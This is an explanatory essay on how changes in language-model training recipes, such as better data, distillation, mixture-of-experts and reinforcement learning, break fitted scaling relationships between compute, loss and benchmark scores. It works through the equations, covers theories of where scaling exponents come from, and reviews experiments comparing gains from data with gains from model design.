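# How changes in training recipes break fitted scaling relationships

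## What a fitted scaling relationship assumes

A scaling relationship is a curve, fitted to existing language models, that gives a model's performance as a function of the computation used to train it. AI developers use these curves to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Researchers outside the companies use them to estimate the performance a given amount of computation will produce, and forecasters use them to project what future models will be able to do. Each curve is fitted to models trained in a particular way, and it may not describe models trained differently.

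*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. Post-training is all the training after that, from fine-tuning on selected examples to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns to favor those that earn a reward. Most scaling research counts only pretraining, so "training compute" without a qualifier means pretraining compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, estimate it with the common approximation C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens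 takes about 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

*Loss* is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text held out from training. Lower is better.

The *training recipe* is everything about a model's training except the amount of compute: the data, the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the division of compute between model size and the amount of training text, and any post-training. In practice, a recipe has many parts. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 alone.

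### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

The usual curve for loss is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with C FLOP, and E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. The reducible part of the loss is A·C^(−a), where A sets its size and the scaling exponent a sets how fast it shrinks. With invented values of E = 1.8, a = 0.05, and a reducible part of 1.0 at 10^21 FLOP, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls from 2.80 to 2.69. Another factor of ten brings it to 2.59. Because these changes are so small, an error in E or a that is too small to notice among the small runs can substantially affect predictions for runs with a few factors of ten more compute.

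Benchmark scores need a different shape, because they have a bottom (zero, or the score from guessing) and a top. The common choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, in the logarithm of compute:

S(C) = σ(b₀ + b₁·log₁₀ C), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here b₁ sets how steep the curve is, and the score passes 50% where log₁₀ C equals −b₀/b₁. With b₁ = 2, a tenfold increase in compute raises a score of 50% to 88%, but a score of 2% only to about 13%. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses this plain form for models that differ only in scale. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds a fitted floor and ceiling, so the curve can start at the guessing rate and level off below 100%.

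A fit can go from compute to score in one step. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a power law, instead of a sigmoid, directly to runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The fit's average error was below 3 percentage points on held-out models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The more traditional method has two steps. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a paper on cleaning web text for training, uses the power law above to predict a large model's loss from its compute, with separate values of E, A and a for each dataset. It then uses a sigmoid to predict the model's accuracy from that loss.

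Predicting loss from compute and then benchmark score from loss is useful because small models often score no better than chance on a hard benchmark, which leaves no trend to extend, while their loss is already improving smoothly. The first step assumes that compute alone determines loss, which fails if some models are small and trained on unusually large amounts of text. Two models can have the same FLOP count and quite different losses, so *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses parameter count (N) and training tokens (D) separately in this step. The second step assumes that models with the same loss always get the same score. It is also somewhat fragile because the fitted sigmoid is sensitive to the fitting procedure's starting values, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes.

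### Extending a curve from small runs to a large one

To forecast a large model's performance, a developer trains a series of small models under one recipe, fits the constants of a scaling relationship to their results and extends the curve to the large model's compute. One can test this method on existing models by leaving out the one trained with the most compute, fitting the curve to the rest and comparing its prediction with the actual result. Schaeffer and colleagues did this on school mathematics problems with Pythia, a public family of eight models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters. When models had a single attempt per problem, the forecasts became reliable only once the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. A forecast can therefore fail because it extrapolates too far, even when the recipe stays the same.

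OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a historical example. OpenAI wanted to predict GPT-4's final loss before paying for the whole run. It fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, the power law above in different notation (b is negative and c is the floor), to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on its own codebase, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and describes it as highly accurate.

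OpenAI then forecast something closer to a capability, GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It based the forecast on models with at most one thousandth of the compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. OpenAI predicted an average of the logarithm of the pass rate, which it found approximately follows a power law in compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how smaller models had done on them. The report shows a close match for the third-easiest group and says the predictions for the others were almost as accurate, the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. No such method would have worked on some other tasks, such as Hindsight Neglect, where accuracy had been falling as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

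OpenAI trained its small models with the same methodology as GPT-4, using optimisation methods it had built specifically to behave predictably across scales. It is hard to be more exact about what was held fixed, because the GPT-4 report withholds the architecture, data and training compute, and its charts set GPT-4's compute to 1. Post-training also happened to leave the average score unchanged on the multiple-choice questions from the human exams in the report. As long as post-training changes scores so little, a curve fitted to pretraining compute can also describe the finished model's performance.

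A public counterpart now exists, with a recipe that anyone can inspect. Delphi is a set of models from Marin, an open model-building project, with budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. According to the model card for marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the largest run's final loss while using 300 times less compute than that run. The recipe fixes the architecture, the tokenizer, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and a mixture of three public text collections. The learning rate changes with the length of the run by a formula set in advance, so holding a recipe constant across scales means keeping such formulas the same, not the values they produce.

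Delphi's forecasts of benchmark scores still depend on other people's recipes. The sigmoid in its second step comes from a pool of outside models, so the forecast works only if loss and accuracy are related in Delphi as they are in that pool. Scores are also much harder to forecast than loss. van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a standard sigmoid to the Delphi models of up to 10^20 FLOP and forecast the largest model's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. The forecast was 13 percentage points below the actual score of 25.9%, even though the recipe had not changed.

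### Three uses that need different assumptions

In the GPT-4 and Delphi forecasts, each developer extrapolated from its own recipe. A developer in this position knows the compute exactly, controls everything else and can rerun the small models if something looks wrong. It must assume that the mathematical form holds over the distance of the extrapolation and that the large run follows the same recipe as the small ones. If the developer improves the data mixture, it can train a new set of small models and fit again.

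An outsider who fits one curve to many developers' models has none of this control. Zhang and colleagues worked with about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly evaluated models, most of them fine-tuned by different people in different ways. An average would mostly reflect the mixture of good and bad fine-tuning, so they estimated a *capability boundary*, the score that 98% of models at a given training compute do not exceed. At 10^24 FLOP they put it at 0.54 on a set of hard competition mathematics problems and 0.83 on a test of following instructions. They describe the boundary as conditional on the training practice of the models in the sample, so an outsider who relies on it assumes that the range of recipes in use stays roughly the same. The horizontal axis records the pretraining compute of the base model, so a hundred models fine-tuned from the same base all sit at the same point on it, however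 much compute was used to fine-tune them.

A forecaster projecting future models has to assume still more, because neither the compute nor the recipe exists yet. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, a post by an outside forecaster, reviews the forecaster's own prediction, which assumed, among other simplifications, that GPT-4 would contain no significant algorithmic advances. The forecaster estimated GPT-4's compute, derived a loss from that, and used the loss to predict a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The predicted score was 79.4%, above the previous record of 75.2% but 7 points below the 86.4% that OpenAI reported. The error might come from the compute estimate, from the step between loss and score, or from a better recipe, and one score isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

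Forecasters can also assume that the recipe improves at a steady rate. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) treats compute as a main determinant of capability but assumes that the compute needed for a given performance falls over time. It cites image classification, where the compute needed had halved every nine months. Assuming steady improvement is more realistic than assuming a fixed recipe, but a sudden improvement would still violate the assumption.

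### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare recipes, researchers need a unit, and the usual one is compute itself. Davidson and colleagues introduced *compute-equivalent gain* in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) for improvements made after pretraining. They looked for pairs of models in which a smaller, enhanced model could be set against a larger one without the enhancement, as similar as possible in other respects, and took the gain from the difference in training compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, state the idea formally for whole recipes: the gain is f(C) if the new recipe, using C/f(C) of compute, matches the old recipe using C. For example:

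The old recipe scores 60% with 10^24 FLOP. The new recipe reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fourfold gain in compute efficiency.

The f(C) notation lets the gain differ between small and large budgets, which is one of several ways a recipe change can move a curve.

Even a gain of 4 can change the loss only slightly. With the invented numbers from earlier, a developer with 10^23 FLOP would get a loss of 2.59 with the old recipe and 2.54 with the new one, a difference of about 2%. That is ten times the error of the Delphi forecast, so a developer with a well-controlled curve would notice it at once, but an outsider working from scattered benchmark scores might well miss it.

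Four changes have mattered most since 2024, none of them a new invention in that year.

- Developers filter, rewrite and synthesise their training data, so that a token of text teaches more than a token of ordinary web text did.
- Through distillation, they train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually a stronger one, whose own training compute does not appear in the student's count.
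- Mixture-of-experts (MoE) architectures use only some of their parameters for each token, which breaks the simple link between a model's size and its compute.
- Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model for reaching correct answers after writing out intermediate steps, and it adds capability after the pretraining count has closed.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, though more pretraining compute also continues to help. If so, pretraining compute still has some predictive value, but a curve fitted to older models would tend to underestimate the performance of newer ones.

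### When a recipe change counts as a regime change

Recipes change all the time, but most changes are too small to matter to a forecast. A *regime change* is one large enough to break a curve. To make that claim testable, a forecaster fits a curve to models trained before the change and states an interval that should contain, say, nine in ten new models. The curve has broken if far more than one in ten of the models trained after the change fall outside the interval, and nearly all of those fall on the same side. Both conditions are necessary. If the misses are scattered above and below the interval, the interval was too narrow. If the new models lean steadily to one side but stay inside the interval, the forecast had already allowed for that drift.

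With a capability boundary, this is a matter of counting models. If 98% of models should fall on or below the boundary, about one of 50 new models should land above it. If ten do, coverage is 80% instead of 98%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new class of recipe would appear as this kind of systematic under-coverage in the next period. The ten would need to come from several base models, however, because ten fine-tuned versions of a single release are closer to one observation than to ten.

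Some misses that look like regime changes have other causes. The new models may lie far beyond the compute range of the old ones, where a curve can fail even if the recipe hasn't changed, as with Pythia. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by scoring new models only where the two ranges overlap. The compute figures may also be wrong, since outsiders often have to estimate them. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research, that the choice of equation, training set-up and optimisation method can each affect the fitted law and the conclusions drawn from it. A regime change is also always relative to a particular curve and measure, so the same new recipe could break a curve for mathematics but not one for general knowledge.

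## Theory of how a recipe change alters the curve

A new recipe can invalidate a fitted curve in five ways. It can multiply the value of all compute by a constant, change the scaling exponent, or move the curve's floor or ceiling. It can also add an input that the compute axis leaves out, or change how loss translates into a benchmark score. The kind of change determines how large the forecast error is, whether it grows with compute, and whether a developer could have caught it in small trial runs.

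### Multipliers, exponents and limits

A constant multiplier is the simplest case. If each FLOP under the new recipe does the work of g FLOP under the old one, then

L_new(C) = L_old(gC) = E + A·g^(−a)·C^(−a)

On a logarithmic compute axis, the whole curve shifts left by log₁₀ g and keeps its shape. A forecaster who keeps using the old curve overestimates the reducible loss by the same percentage at every compute budget. With a = 0.05 and a fourfold gain, the overestimate is 7%.

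For benchmark scores, the old curve's error depends on the position on the sigmoid. Suppose the logit, the number inside σ, rises by 1.5 with each tenfold increase in compute. A recipe change equivalent to ten times the compute then adds 1.5 to the logit everywhere on the curve. Where the old curve forecasts 50%, the new model scores σ(1.5), or about 82%, but where it forecasts 95%, the new model scores only about 99%. The same compute multiplier can therefore raise the score a lot on one benchmark and very little on another.

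A changed exponent is more treacherous. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.10) under the old recipe and as C^(−0.12) under the new one, and that the two are equal at 10^20 FLOP. An old-recipe model with C FLOP then matches a new-recipe model with C′ FLOP when

(C′/10^20)^0.12 = (C/10^20)^0.10

Solving for C′ gives a compute-equivalent gain, C/C′, of (C/10^20)^(1/6). This is a *scale-dependent gain*: it is 1 at 10^20 FLOP, about 3.2 at 10^23 and 10 at 10^26. A developer who compared the recipes at 10^20 FLOP would conclude that the new one made no difference. At 10^18 FLOP, where the gain is only 0.46, the developer would find the new recipe worse and might well abandon it. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) note in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* that the methods that do best at small scale are often no longer the best at larger scale.

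These figures take C to be the old recipe's compute, as the definition of the gain requires. A forecaster usually knows the new model's compute and wants to know how much compute the old recipe would need to match it. The factors calculated this way are larger, at 4.0 for a new model with 10^23 FLOP and 15.8 for one with 10^26 FLOP. If the benchmark score depends only on loss and follows the sigmoid above, a new model with 10^26 FLOP will score 86% when the old curve predicts 50%.

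A new recipe may also lower the floor of the loss, from E to E − δ. The old curve is then too high by δ at every budget, but the old recipe needs a larger and larger multiple of compute to make up that difference as the curve flattens. With the invented values from the previous section (E = 1.8, a = 0.05, a reducible part of 1.0 at 10^21 FLOP) and δ = 0.05, a model trained with the new recipe on 10^21 FLOP matches one trained with the old recipe on 2.8 times as much. The factor is 3.7 at 10^23 FLOP and 6.4 at 10^26. Someone who looked only at these factors could easily mistake their growth for a change of exponent.

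A recipe can affect the floor because a model's own floor can be higher than the limit set by the fixed held-out text alone, which is the error that even a perfect predictor would make on it. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives the relevant quantity, the uncertainty about the next token that remains once a predictor has read the previous n tokens. This uncertainty shrinks as n grows, so a model that can read only a short stretch of text has a higher floor than one with a longer context window.

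Benchmark scores have a ceiling as well. Suppose the score is u·σ(b₀ + b₁·log₁₀ C), where u is the ceiling, and u rises from 0.80 to 0.95 because new post-training stops models from losing marks for badly formatted answers. The old curve then underestimates the score by less than one percentage point where σ is 0.05, and by more than 13 points where σ is 0.9.

### Inputs off the axis and a changed link

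Let Z be an input that the compute axis omits: the training compute of a teacher, the compute spent on reinforcement learning, or inference compute (what a trained model spends while answering). Suppose that scores really follow

S = σ(b₀ + b₁·log₁₀ C + b₂·log₁₀ Z)

If Z was the same for all the old models, the fitted b₀ absorbs its effect and the curve still fits them well. If Z grew in proportion to C^q, the fitted slope is b₁ + q·b₂, and the forecaster attributes the effects of both C and Z to compute. In either case, the forecast fails once developers change Z independently of C. Multiplying Z by k adds b₂·log₁₀ k to the logit. With b₁ = 1.5 and b₂ = 0.75, a hundredfold increase in Z has the same effect as a tenfold compute multiplier, and a forecast of 50% again becomes 82%.

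Unlike a multiplier, Z can keep rising. Plotting the sum of C and Z doesn't help much. If a developer raises reinforcement-learning compute from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP for a model with 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, the total rises by only 1%, and a curve fitted to totals will predict almost no improvement. Users can also change inference compute after training has ended, so a single model has a range of scores rather than one point on the chart.

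The remaining kind of change affects only forecasts that go through loss. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, describe the usual second step, which in slightly different notation is

S(L) = h/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + m

Here m sets the bottom of the curve, h sets its height, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway up, and k is negative because scores rise as loss falls. If a new recipe raises L₀, a model reaches the halfway score at a higher loss than before. A forecaster still using the old L₀ can then get the score wrong even with a perfect prediction of the loss.

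Loss is an average over many kinds of text. As Hu and colleagues point out, two models can have the same average with different distributions behind it, and perhaps different capabilities. For example, a validation set might be half mathematics and half ordinary prose. One model has a loss of 1.8 on the mathematics and 2.2 on the prose. A second model, trained on more mathematics, has losses of 1.6 and 2.4. Both average 2.0. If each 0.1 reduction in mathematics loss adds 0.5 to the logit of the score on a mathematics benchmark, and the first model scores 50%, the second would score 73%.

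Hu and colleagues also tested this step in isolation. They fitted curves from loss to accuracy on 66 tasks, using models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters trained on 24 datasets. They then used the curves to predict the accuracy of new models from their true validation loss, so errors in forecasting loss could not affect the results. On Pythia models and on OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which mixes attention with recurrent layers, the errors were around four times as large as on repeats of the original training runs with a new random seed. This was true of both the logistic curve and a more flexible curve with a break in it. The new models differed from the original ones in training data, size and architecture at once, so we can't tell from this test which difference caused the larger errors.

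### What small runs reveal

A developer who repeats the small runs under the new recipe can catch some of these changes before paying for the large run.

| What the recipe changes | What small runs show | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Value of all compute | The full gain, even at a single budget | Whether the gain really is constant |
| Scaling exponent | A different slope, if the runs span several budgets | The whole effect, if there is one budget near the crossing point |
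| Floor of the loss | A lower loss, easily mistaken for a multiplier | The growth of the gain with compute |
| Ceiling of the score | Almost nothing while scores are low | Most of the effect |
| An input off the axis | Its effect, but only if the runs vary that input | Whether larger models benefit more or less from it |
| Link between loss and score | Nothing in the loss, and a shift in scores only where small models beat chance | The shift on benchmarks that are too hard for small models |

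Whether a developer detects a change in the exponent depends largely on how they run the trial. In the example with exponents of 0.10 and 0.12, the new recipe's reducible loss is 9.6% higher than the old recipe's at 10^18 FLOP and equal to it at 10^20. If reducible loss is a third of the total, the total loss differs by about 3% at 10^18 FLOP. A careful series of runs would detect that difference, but a single comparison at 10^20 FLOP would not.

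### Where exponents come from

If recipe changes only introduced constant multipliers, forecasters could measure each multiplier with little compute and shift their curves to match. Whether recipe changes also alter the exponents depends on what determines the exponents, and theorists disagree about that.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, including pieces of knowledge, that a model either has or lacks each one, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th skill is useful on a fraction of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then a model that has learned the first n skills has an added loss from the skills it lacks that is proportional to n^(−α). The smooth power law in the loss is then an average over thousands of small jumps.

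If every skill takes up the same amount of a model's capacity, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). For data, the assumption is that a model must see a fixed number of examples, τ, before it learns a skill. With D examples, the last skill learned satisfies D·n^(−(α+1)) ∝ τ, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

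In these formulas, an architecture that needs half as many parameters or examples per skill changes a constant but not the exponent. Filtering the training data can change the exponent. Michaud and colleagues use the same skill frequencies for training and testing, but filtering changes only the training frequencies. Suppose it makes rare skills less rare, so that the training frequencies fall as k^(−(α′+1)) with α′ smaller than α. The same derivation then gives a test loss that falls as D^(−α/(α′+1)). With α = 0.4, lowering α′ from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the exponent from 0.29 to 0.33. On this theory, better data can produce a gain that grows with scale, which small trials would understate.

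The evidence for the theory is good on an artificial problem and suggestive on language. Michaud and colleagues built a task from 500 subtasks with power-law frequencies. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. But in Pythia language models, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, so under the theory a typical token would have to draw on many skills at once. Michaud and colleagues call the match between skill frequencies and the measured exponent tentative.

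Factors other than frequency may also determine the order of learning. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) surveys rival accounts in which some skills are prerequisites for others. The optimiser can matter too, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025). The time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent, the most basic training method. If every skill took the same number of steps, the exponent for training steps would be α rather than α/(α+1), or 0.4 rather than 0.29 in the example.

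Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent from statistics measured in the text. The correlation between tokens falls with the distance n between them as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, the measured correlations have random noise of about P^(−1/2). A model can learn to use a distant token only when the correlation exceeds this noise, which limits it to distances up to about P^(1/(2β)). With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty that more context would remove falls as n^(−γ). Substituting the maximum distance for n shows that the reducible loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)), with no free parameters to fit.

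Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of short synthetic children's stories, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the prediction is 0.141. They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch, and the losses fell at about the predicted rates. The exponent differed between the two texts but stayed the same across the architectures. They expect many deep architectures to share exponents but differ, perhaps substantially, in the constant in front, though they allow that an undiscovered architecture could have a better exponent. Their test covers only the regime where data are the bottleneck, and the usable context reached a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens with context windows of 100,000 or more.

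Two other derivations also trace the exponent to the data. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the scaling law from the power law in word frequencies, through the growth of vocabulary and entropy. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) recovers Michaud and colleagues' exponents in one regime, but in another, performance is limited by how closely a model can approximate the data distribution. Changing the data could then alter an exponent by moving training from one regime to the other.

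Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, reject the premise that exponents come from the data. They attribute them to three generic features of today's models:

- Models compute probabilities with the softmax function, which makes it slow to learn sharply peaked predictions. This part of the loss falls as the one-third power of training time, and so of training tokens.
- Models represent more features than they have dimensions, and the features interfere with each other. This part falls in inverse proportion to width.
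- Successive layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, which gives a part that falls in inverse proportion to depth.

With width and depth in the best ratio, the loss falls as N^(−1/3) and D^(−1/3). Since the best division of compute increases N and D equally, each as C^(1/2), the result is

L(C) = c/C^(1/6) + E

In this account, data and architecture affect only the coefficient c. A recipe that lowers c by 10% has the same effect as multiplying compute by 0.9^(−6), or about 1.9. This multiplier is the same at every budget, so even a small trial would reveal it. Liu and Gore expect mixture-of-experts models to behave the same way as long as the three mechanisms still operate.

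They present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence doesn't yet settle it. They mostly fix the exponents at the theoretical values and show that the loss data of three model families are consistent with them. They also fitted the exponent for training time freely in four Pythia models and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. This is a better test, but all four models had the same training data. Testing the claim that the exponent stays the same when the data changes requires models that differ in data and little else.

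There is more agreement about architecture. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) proves upper bounds on the error of MoE models and finds the same exponents as for dense models when size is measured in active parameters. Choosing which experts handle each token adds a term that grows only logarithmically with the number of experts. These are worst-case bounds under simplifying assumptions, so real models may do better. They do show that measuring size by the wrong parameter count can make the exponent appear to change even when learning has not. For example, if developers make larger models sparser, so that total parameters grow as the 1.2 power of active parameters, an exponent of 0.12 in active parameters becomes 0.10 in total parameters.

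Most of these theories predict that an ordinary change of architecture acts as a multiplier, but they differ on the effect of changing the data. All of them are about pretraining loss. They don't predict how much a teacher, reinforcement learning or inference compute will add, or how loss translates into scores, and much of the change since 2024 has been in these areas.

### Breaks beyond the data

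Liu and Gore suggest a way to reconcile their theory with that of Cagnetta and colleagues. Early in training, while a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, the exponent depends on the data and is around 0.14 to 0.19. Later the predictions sharpen and the exponent rises toward one third. If Liu and Gore are right, a curve can bend even when the recipe stays fixed.

Caballero and colleagues devised a formula for curves of this kind, the *broken neural scaling law*. With a single break it is

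y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is the loss or error, x is compute or another quantity that developers scale up, and a is the floor. The break is at x = d. Well below it, the bracket is close to 1 and the reducible part falls with exponent c₀; well above it, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the transition is, and small values give a sharp corner. Each additional break adds another bracket. Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones on held-out larger scales, and this formula extrapolated best on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks.

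It can't locate a break that lies beyond the data, however. Below the break, the bracket lowers the logarithm of the reducible part by c₁·f·ln(1 + (x/d)^(1/f)). With c₁ = 0.3 and the largest run at half the break point, a gradual break (f = 1) already puts the reducible part 11% below the original line, and a careful developer would see the curve bending. A sharp break (f = 0.1) lowers it by only 0.003%. Moving that sharp break from twice the largest run to a thousand times the largest run would change the existing points by no more than 0.003%, so every location in between fits the data equally well, as does no break at all.

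Caballero and colleagues demonstrated the problem on four-digit addition. They trained small transformers on between 144 and 1,008 examples and averaged over more than 1,000 random seeds at each dataset size. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had infinitely many seeds, they still needed points up to 415, practically at the break.

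Other formulas have a milder form of the same weakness. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits loss with the sum of two power laws and a shared floor, and notes that even simplified theoretical models need a similar form. The term with the smaller exponent fades more slowly, so it can be negligible in small runs and important in large ones. With exponents of 0.20 and 0.02, a term that makes up 5% of the reducible loss at the start makes up 39% after a millionfold increase in compute. Most fitting methods also return a single best curve, although such extrapolations are inherently uncertain, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues.

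A change of recipe can look just like a break within a single recipe. If developers used the recipe with exponent 0.10 for every model up to 10^20 FLOP and the one with exponent 0.12 for every larger model, the combined chart would show a broken power law with d = 10^20, c₀ = 0.10 and c₁ = 0.02. A developer can find a break within one recipe by training larger models until the curve bends, but runs under the old recipe can't show at what scale developers will replace it or what the new exponent will be.

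## Experiments on training data

Theorists disagree about whether better data multiplies the value of compute by a constant or changes the scaling exponent. To find out, researchers train the same architecture on different text. In small models, better text makes a large difference. Results are much less consistent on how that difference changes as compute grows, and some suggest that strict filtering eventually does harm.

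### Data against models

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the contributions of data and model recipe (here, everything except the data) to progress in pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public corpus. The model recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in optimiser, positional encoding, normalisation and initialisation, among other things. The earliest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a classifier to select the web text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data and the reverse, at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP.

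Loss can't rank corpora fairly. If every model is tested on the same held-out text, the corpus that most resembles that text has an advantage unrelated to quality. If each model is tested on held-out text from its own corpus, the most repetitive corpus scores best, because repetitive text is easy to predict. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI compares its base models since GPT-3.5 by their loss on the company's codebase, but it warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Patel and Han therefore used OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, instead of loss.

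On a chart of benchmark score against compute, a compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal distance between two curves, so a small error in score can produce a large error in the gain. If scores rise by 5 points with each tenfold increase in compute, an error of one point changes the estimated compute multiplier by a factor of 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. Patel and Han acknowledge that benchmark scores made their results noisier, and they ran several random seeds to compensate.

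At 10^19 FLOP, the gain over six years was 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from models, or 1.51-fold and 1.24-fold a year. A formula in which each corpus and each model recipe adds a fixed number of points explains 88% of the variance in scores, so the two hardly depended on each other. Yet the joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with 44-fold if the separate gains are multiplied. These results are compatible because adding points to a score is equivalent to multiplying compute only where the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

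Patel and Han doubt that the ratio between data and models would hold for a frontier model. The largest known pretraining runs use around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 million times their biggest budget. A large model can probably absorb poor text that would waste a small model's limited capacity. They also think model research contributed most by preventing the unstable training and memory shortages that would have made large runs impossible, a benefit that a comparison at 10^19 FLOP does not measure. The choice of test also matters, because a classifier that selects text for its measured effect on models may favour text that happens to suit multiple-choice questions.

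### How much "algorithmic progress" is data

Forecasters often divide progress into compute and a remainder called algorithmic progress. Beren, a blogger with experience in the field, argues that most of the remainder comes from data. For example, he considers Qwen3's architecture and training set-up practically identical to Llama 2's, although Qwen3 performs far better. He proposed almost the same experiment that Patel and Han ran, testing old and new recipes with both old and new datasets at fixed compute, and predicted that the datasets would matter more. The Qwen3 comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the two models differ in much more than data, and newer datasets are also closer to what the benchmarks test.

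Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also allows that data quality may account for most software progress. The accounting by Gundlach and colleagues seems to point the other way. Of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that an earlier study had estimated over 11 years, they could explain 6,930-fold with specific changes other than data. Read naively, this leaves a factor of 3 at most for data. A co-author, replying to Beren's post, rejects that inference for capabilities in general, because the accounting uses loss and nobody understands well how loss relates to performance on tasks. Better data may improve benchmark scores much more than it improves the loss on a fixed text, so a factor of 3 measured by loss and a factor of 12 measured by benchmarks need not conflict.

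The answer also depends on what counts as data. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on Patel's website, treats reinforcement learning as a way of generating synthetic data, in which the model produces many attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model learns to predict those. By that definition, nearly all recent progress is progress in data, but only because the definition includes a separate training stage that uses its own compute. For forecasting, it's more useful to treat data and reinforcement learning separately.

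### Offset or exponent

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality term to the usual formula for loss in terms of parameters N and training tokens D:

L(N, D, Q) = A/N^α + B/(D^β·Q^γ) + E

Q is 1 for clean data and falls toward 0 as the data get worse. The amount of clean data that would give the same loss is D·Q^(γ/β). This amount is proportional to D, so a given level of quality scales the equivalent amount of clean data by the same factor, Q^(γ/β), whatever the size of the dataset.

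Subramanyam and colleagues tested the formula by damaging text on purpose. In the language-modelling runs, they replaced half of the tokens in up to half of the documents with random ones, then trained small models on 100 million to 10 billion tokens. The fitted values of β and γ were both about 0.40, and the exponent for the equivalent amount of data, γ/β, is almost exactly 1. Damaging half of the documents therefore raised the loss as much as discarding half of the dataset, even though three quarters of the tokens were intact. This is evidence against the researchers' view that a γ below 1 means models tolerate noise well. The extra loss followed the formula at all three dataset sizes, which supports a constant exponent for this kind of damage. However, random token swaps poorly represent the differences between real corpora.

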